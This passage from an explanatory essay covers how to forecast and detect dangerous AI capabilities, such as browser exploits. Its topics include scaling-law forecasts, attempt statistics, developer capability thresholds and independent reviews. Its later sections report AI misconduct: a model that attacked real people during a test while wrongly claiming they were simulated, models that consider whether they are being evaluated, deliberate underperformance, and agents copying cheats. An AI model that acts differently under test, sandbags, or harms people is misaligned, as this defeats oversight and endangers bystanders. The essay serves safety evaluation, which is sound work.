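If the prerequisite appeared on day 50 of a training run, the ability would be expected around day 60. The range Howe used for testing, 1.11 to 1.36 times, corresponds to days 55 to 68.

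Watching for a prerequisite can also give false alarms. Howe built an artificial language in which looking at the previous token was useful for other reasons, and trained ten models in ways that prevented them from learning induction. The alarm still went off for all ten. The false alarms stopped when Howe also required a slight improvement in the model's behaviour. This suggests that one ingredient of an exploit, such as reading memory addresses, would be weak evidence that the exploit was coming if the model also needed that ingredient for ordinary programming.

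Howe studied one ability with a known prerequisite, and says that most capabilities of concern have no known prerequisite. Forecasting is also hard because frontier developers usually have a single training run, with no similar runs to calibrate the forecast.

Differences between training runs also limit forecasts based on loss. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a post about experiments by Baherwani and colleagues, notes that Pythia models of the same size had similar training losses but very different abilities, depending on their random starting weights. For abilities like these, even a perfect forecast of the loss would give only the probability that a model has them.

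### Borrowing evidence from other models

Outsiders usually can't train a series of models, but they can compare existing ones. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses standard test scores for 77 models from 21 families. One summary score explained nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three explained about 97%.

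They then predicted the log-odds of success on harder tasks from these three scores. They fitted the relationship on 47 weaker models and tested it on 30 stronger ones, using tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. The predictions were often accurate even when the weaker models did only slightly better than chance, and they were much more accurate than predictions from training compute. Ruan and colleagues also published forecasts in May 2024, which held up well when they checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

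In a separate test, they predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from models that scored at least 10 percentage points lower. This is encouraging for forecasting dangerous capabilities, since many of them require a model to act as an agent. But the method only predicts how well a model with certain general scores will do on a task, so forecasters still have to estimate when such a model will exist. It could also underestimate the hacking ability of a model trained specifically for hacking, because the model's general scores would not fully reflect that training.

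Scores on multiple-choice tests are especially hard to forecast. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the problem to the probabilities that models give to the wrong answers. A model that gives the right option a probability of 40% answers correctly if the other three options have 20% each, but incorrectly if one of them has 60%. A forecaster has to predict the probability of each wrong option too, and errors in these predictions don't cancel out over many questions.

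Schaeffer and colleagues found that, on one science test, the probability models assigned to the right answer was strongly correlated with training compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. The proportion fell to 40% when they instead measured the right answer's share of the total probability on the listed options. Tests that require a working exploit avoid this problem because they list no wrong options and guessing almost never succeeds.

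Later results have been mixed. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published data on how task performance varies with pretraining loss. After a suitable transformation, a straight line fitted the data closely in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on the histories of publicly available models to predict how accuracy will change, instead of choosing a formula. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for forecasts from S-shaped curves. This is an improvement for ordinary benchmarks, but an error of about 2 points could hide all the early growth that matters for a dangerous capability. The exploit's success rate, for example, rose by only 1.9 points between the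 second and third models.

### Two ways to be wrong

A forecaster who sees only failures may underestimate the risk. After 1,000 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%. If the log-odds of success then rose by 1.6 per generation, the next three models would succeed about 1.5%, 7% and 27% of the time. If the capability instead arrives in a discrete step, even a true rate of zero is weak evidence that later models will fail. The Pythia models learned to copy a string abruptly, and a forecaster would have had no reason to expect it from their earlier scores on the task.

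The opposite mistake is to trust a curve because it has been smooth so far. The four forecasts for the exploit all fit the same early scores, and an average over many tasks, like METR's time horizons, can stay smooth while performance on a single task jumps. Performance can also depart from the curve when people change how they use a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, which models did much better once people prompted them to work step by step. It concludes that researchers can't yet tell whether new methods will make emergence easier to forecast.

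Giving each explanation a probability and updating it as evidence comes in would be more informative than averaging the forecasts. For the fifth model, the four rows of the table average 33% but range from 5% to 60%. A score of 11% for the fourth model would nearly rule out the 5% ceiling. A score of 4% would count heavily against the first two explanations but would not show whether a missing step was about to arrive.

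The date also depends on what counts as arrival. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker who can make 100 of them has about a 10% chance of at least one success with the first model, 39% with the second and 91% with the third. For a patient attacker, the capability therefore arrived with the third model, even though a model that succeeds most of the time, which the developer originally asked about, is still two or three generations away.

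## Spotting a dangerous capability early

An attacker who makes enough attempts can succeed with a capability that the developer has never seen work. If the developer in the browser example had made only 100 attempts with each of the first three models, the first model, with a true success rate of 0.1%, would have had a 90% chance of failing every time. That chance would have been 61% for the second model (0.5%) and 9% for the third (2.4%).

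### What a run of failures can rule out

After n attempts without a success, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It gives the success rate at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

A hundred straight failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 3%, which is higher than that of any of the three models. To lower that bound to 0.1%, the developer would need 3,000 straight failures.

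With very few attempts, the shortcut slightly overestimates the upper bound. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts at The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, so the exact upper bound on its success rate is 26%, not 30%. Mythos Preview succeeded three times in ten, but the two models' true success rates could be much closer together than their scores are.

The rule assumes that the attempts are independent and all have the same chance of success. Repeated attempts at the same few targets break this assumption. For example, a model might always be able to exploit 5% of browser flaws and never the rest, so its average success rate is 5%. If a tester picks ten flaws and tries each one ten times, there is a 60% chance that all 100 attempts fail, and the tester would then wrongly conclude from the rule that the rate is below 3%. With one attempt at each of 100 different flaws, the chance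 that every attempt fails is only 0.6%.

The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. An attacker with better prompts, better tools or a larger computing budget may have a higher success rate. Anthropic (2026) admits in its record of changes to its safety policy that some of its early tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several answers.

### When the attacker can retry

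If the true success rate is at the upper bound, another n attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. So a test in which every attempt failed gives little reassurance about an attacker who can make as many attempts as the tester did.

To be 95% confident that an attacker with k attempts has at most a 10% chance of success, the tester needs

n = k × ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 ≈ 28k

attempts, all of them failures. For an attacker with 1,000 attempts, that means about 28,000. Anthropic's Firefox test cost very roughly $10 per run, so a test of this size would cost about $280,000. A large developer could afford that for one important task, but probably not for hundreds of tasks or for simulations that take many hours.

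Retrying can also be risky for the attacker. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and a 1% chance of getting the attacker's account closed, the attacker has only about a 9% chance of succeeding before losing the account. This protection disappears if the attacker can download the model and run it privately. The success rate a developer can tolerate therefore depends on how it releases the model.

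### Looking for the missing parts

Someone who believes in discrete skills would test the parts of a capability separately, which can take far fewer attempts than testing the whole. The untrained model completes the five-step exploit from the section on reinforcement learning once in 100,000 attempts, but 100 attempts at each step would almost certainly produce successes on all five.

To test the fourth step alone, however, the tester has to supply correct results for the first three, so somebody must already know how to write the exploit. A model might also find a route the tester hadn't thought of. AISI's network simulation partly avoids the first problem because it records how far each attempt gets. Opus 4.6 was getting about halfway before any model completed the whole attack. That was a useful warning, but it could not show how hard the remaining steps were.

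False alarms, like those in Howe's experiment, are a bigger problem. To limit them, the tester should concentrate on the few ingredients of an exploit that ordinary programming rarely requires.

Testers who can see a model's internal activity can also look there for precursors, such as the quiet features found in small networks. But the evidence for these precursors comes mostly from artificial tasks with known solutions, so finding none in a frontier model does little to show that it is safe.

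Fine-tuning a model on a task can reveal an ability about one model generation early, at least on ordinary benchmarks. But using this method to spot a dangerous capability would require the developer to train a version more dangerous than the one it plans to release.

### Watching which methods a model uses

If capabilities develop through overlapping strategies, it may help to count how often a model tries a promising method, including in failed attempts. If a model uses the method in 4% of attempts and succeeds in 5% of those, its overall success rate is 0.2%. In a hundred attempts, there would be an 18% chance of seeing at least one success, but a 98% chance of seeing the method used at least once.

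This helps much less if the method is rare but reliable. If the model uses the method in 0.4% of attempts and it works half the time, the overall success rate is again 0.2%, but the method has only a 33% chance of appearing in 100 attempts. The rule of three applies to methods as well as successes, so a method that never appears in 100 transcripts could still account for up to 3% of attempts.

Sorting transcripts by hand is expensive, and automated sorting makes mistakes. If a new method appears in 1% of transcripts, and a program catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 2% of the others, the program would flag about 29 of every 1,000 transcripts, and only nine of those would contain the method. A person could check the 29 in about a day, but a developer who plotted the program's raw counts would overestimate the method's share almost threefold.

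When AISI built an automated monitor for cheating in its tests, it revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and used cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how many cases the monitor missed. It treats the resulting counts as lower bounds. A count of methods would need the same checks.

Developers can already search hundreds of millions of transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had reached real computer systems during tests. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, where Anthropic later found a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that this scan flagged. The wider search found the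 same four incidents and no others as serious.

Internet access leaves recognisable traces, such as web addresses, but two ways of attacking a browser may differ only in subtle details. Hacking is still easier to sort by strategy than mental arithmetic, because testers can see in the transcript which commands the model ran and don't have to rely only on its explanations.

A tester can save much of this work by choosing tasks on which the old method fails and the new one works. Singh and colleagues did this with a small network by swapping the labels so that its two methods gave different answers. For exploits, the tester could choose recently disclosed flaws that no old attack works on. OpenAI's test on flaws in V8 was close to this, although it was built to avoid contamination.

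Testing on tasks that the old method never solves can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed to detect a new one. Suppose the old method works on 2% of ordinary tasks, and the model has begun to use a new method, which works half the time, in 1% of attempts. Its overall success rate rises from 2% to about 2.5%, and a tester would need roughly 10,000 attempts to detect the difference reliably. On tasks where the old method never works, the rate rises from zero to 0.5%, and 600 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success, which, if confirmed, would be enough to show that the new method exists.

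Such tasks can't show how often the model uses the new method elsewhere, because a model's method, like a child's, may depend on the task. To measure that, the tester would still have to sort transcripts from ordinary tasks by the method used.

The evidence for tracking methods is promising but indirect. *Select and Improve* showed that models with equal scores but different numbers of methods gained very different amounts from the same training. In children, gesture-speech mismatches improved forecasts only modestly. No frontier developer appears to have published a method-based forecast of a dangerous capability. Of these tests, tasks that only the new method can solve seem the most useful for the effort, because they need fewer attempts and a success is much less likely to be a false alarm than the detection of a prerequisite.

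### Where developers set the alarm

Developers use *capability thresholds* to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) said in May is still the foundation of its approach, has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

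OpenAI sometimes acts before a model crosses a threshold. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, it announced stronger safeguards and more testing, and it now applies the same principle to Critical cyber capabilities. Acting early makes sense if progress is gradual enough for a developer to tell that a model is approaching a threshold.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its early-warning tests are meant to flag a model that could reach one of these levels before the next round of testing. The first version, published in May 2024, aimed for a round of tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

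Anthropic's early policy also included a sixfold safety margin. In October 2024, the company acknowledged that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence. It considered the risk minimal "at present, where capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale", but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. The safety margin therefore depended on the assumption that capabilities improve smoothly, on which the two pictures differ.

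In the quantization model, a margin like this can contain many new skills. If a developer uses six times the compute and increases model size and data in proportion, the data grows by a factor of about 2.4. With the exponent a = 0.5 used earlier, that is enough to learn about 80% more skills. A model with 10,000 skills would gain about 8,000, and the developer could not tell from its earlier failures on an exploit whether the missing skill was among them.

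If competing strategies produce steady growth in log-odds, a developer can choose a safety margin directly. In the browser example, log-odds rose by 1.6 per generation. A developer who wanted one generation's notice before the success rate reached 10% would set the alarm at 2.2%. For two generations' notice, the developer would need to set it at 0.45% and run about 670 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success at that rate. The developer therefore has to choose the safety margin, the interval between tests and the number of attempts together.

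### How often to test

Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six after completing one round three days late. It said the delay had allowed better elicitation and that a longer interval would avoid rushed tests. That is a reasonable trade, because a poor test can miss a capability even if the developer repeats it often. But a lot can change in six months. Anthropic published its Firefox results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview only a month apart.

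Anthropic's current policy relies on Risk Reports that cover several models at once. The first two appeared in February and August 2026, and in May Anthropic revised how it handles updates between reports. OpenAI has built automated tests that it can run more often, since its models' reasoning sometimes improves without a major new training run. It also has experts check that these tests measure the right things.

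The amount of training between tests matters more than the number of weeks between them. In Reflection's model of reinforcement learning, a rare strategy could stay almost invisible for 97% of a run and then take over in the last 3%. A developer who tested only the first and last checkpoints would learn about it too late to change the run. Testing several checkpoints, and adding more once a promising method appears, would be safer than testing on fixed dates.

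### Why a single pass mark is not enough

If models learn dangerous capabilities in discrete steps, the exact pass mark on a test hardly matters, because a model will score either far below it or far above it. But passing only confirms that the model already has the capability. To get earlier notice, the developer needs a list of the skills the model still lacks.

If methods compete, a pass mark can give early warning only if the developer sets it low and tests the model enough times. The trend also matters, because a 2% success rate that has been stable for three model generations is less worrying than one that has grown fivefold in each.

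Developers' thresholds are often harder to apply than a pass mark. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July, states that the company can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It calls instead for a strong argument that the risks are under control.

For AI research, the policy sets two alternative criteria. Models meet the first if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. They meet the second if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research. If effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow about 81-fold at the doubled rate. Anthropic would compare the new rate with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it had seen without much help from AI.

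Even an outside reviewer with extensive access may not be able to tell whether models have crossed such a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review was published in November, almost four months after that date. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain how to combine it.

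Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes regularly about AI safety, reports that METR estimated that research inside Anthropic had sped up by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to Anthropic's decision that the newer Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. The estimate can't settle whether it had, because the range includes values above and below 2. Anthropic also stresses that doubling researchers' productivity need not double the rate of progress.

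The same essay raises the question of what score would have triggered Anthropic's second biology threshold. Graders estimated that the work expert teams did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The time estimates had risen steadily while the feasibility scores stayed low, and Anthropic had not announced what result on either measure would trigger the threshold. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold but doubts that this method would catch a sudden change in advance.

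Tests can also become too easy. According to the cybersecurity blog rud.is' commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have reached their ceiling. Once every new model scores close to 100%, neither a pass mark nor a trend in scores gives any warning.

A threshold set at full automation can also miss dangerous progress before that point. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post, makes this point about OpenAI's High threshold for cyber capabilities, since models could greatly strengthen human hackers before they automate attacks. METR similarly criticised Anthropic's February report for overlooking how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

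The usefulness of a pass mark also depends on the response to it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays Nathan Calvin's criticism that the third version of Anthropic's policy drops unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't show that risks are under control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

### When the model suspects a test

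All these measurements could be misleading if models behave differently when they think someone is testing them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

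A model can consider whether it is in a test without concluding that it is, and can conclude that it is without behaving differently. Anthropic's own tests come closer to measuring an effect. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic searched the model's internal activity for cases where awareness of a test seemed to influence a concrete choice. It found this in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic did not estimate how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

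In the worst case, suspicion of being tested would always prevent harmful behaviour. If the model was suspicious in 96% of 1,000 test runs, only 40 runs would then be informative. If no run showed harm, the upper bound on the rate of harmful behaviour would be about 7% for a model that wasn't suspicious, instead of 0.3%. Nobody has shown that suspicion has such a strong effect, and models may also suspect a test during real use. Testers therefore need to measure how much suspicion changes behaviour as well as how often it occurs.

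Test awareness affects evidence about propensities more than evidence about capabilities. If a model writes a working exploit, it is capable of writing one, whether or not it believed it was being tested. A failure is more ambiguous, because the model may not have tried. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's earlier findings, notes that models could sometimes deliberately underperform when told to, but that AISI had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously.

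Harmful behaviour in a test remains important evidence even if the model thought the situation was simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its test. In replications, the model often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people.

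If a model holds back in tests, its results could look just as if it had acquired a skill in one discrete step. The tester would see only failures, then a high success rate once the model stopped holding back, even though its ability had not changed. A model's tendencies can also change when it doesn't suspect a test, as when agents copied cheats that had worked for their teammates. Testers therefore need to vary the conditions as well as repeat the attempts.

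### Safety arguments that rest on inability

These weaknesses matter most when a developer's main reason for calling a model safe is that it can't do enough harm. Anthropic's policy allows the argument for safety to "rely heavily on capability limitations" when misaligned models first become a plausible threat. Later, the argument should also draw on restrictions, monitoring and evidence about the model's propensities.

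In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

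METR had reached a similar conclusion in May about the risk that Opus 4.6 might automate research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, partly because it relied on a small survey of staff. Later evidence persuaded METR that the model lacked the necessary abilities. This included METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any important field.

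An argument from inability can be sound for today's model but fail for the next. Developers may be able to measure how quickly the argument is weakening if abilities grow through competing strategies, but it could fail after a single training run with little warning if they arrive in discrete steps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes in capabilities and propensities with scale among its limitations, along with the possibility that test awareness is more common than the company believes.

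After such a change, the developer would have to rely on its other defences. Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of the report and, based on examples missing from the public version, thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.
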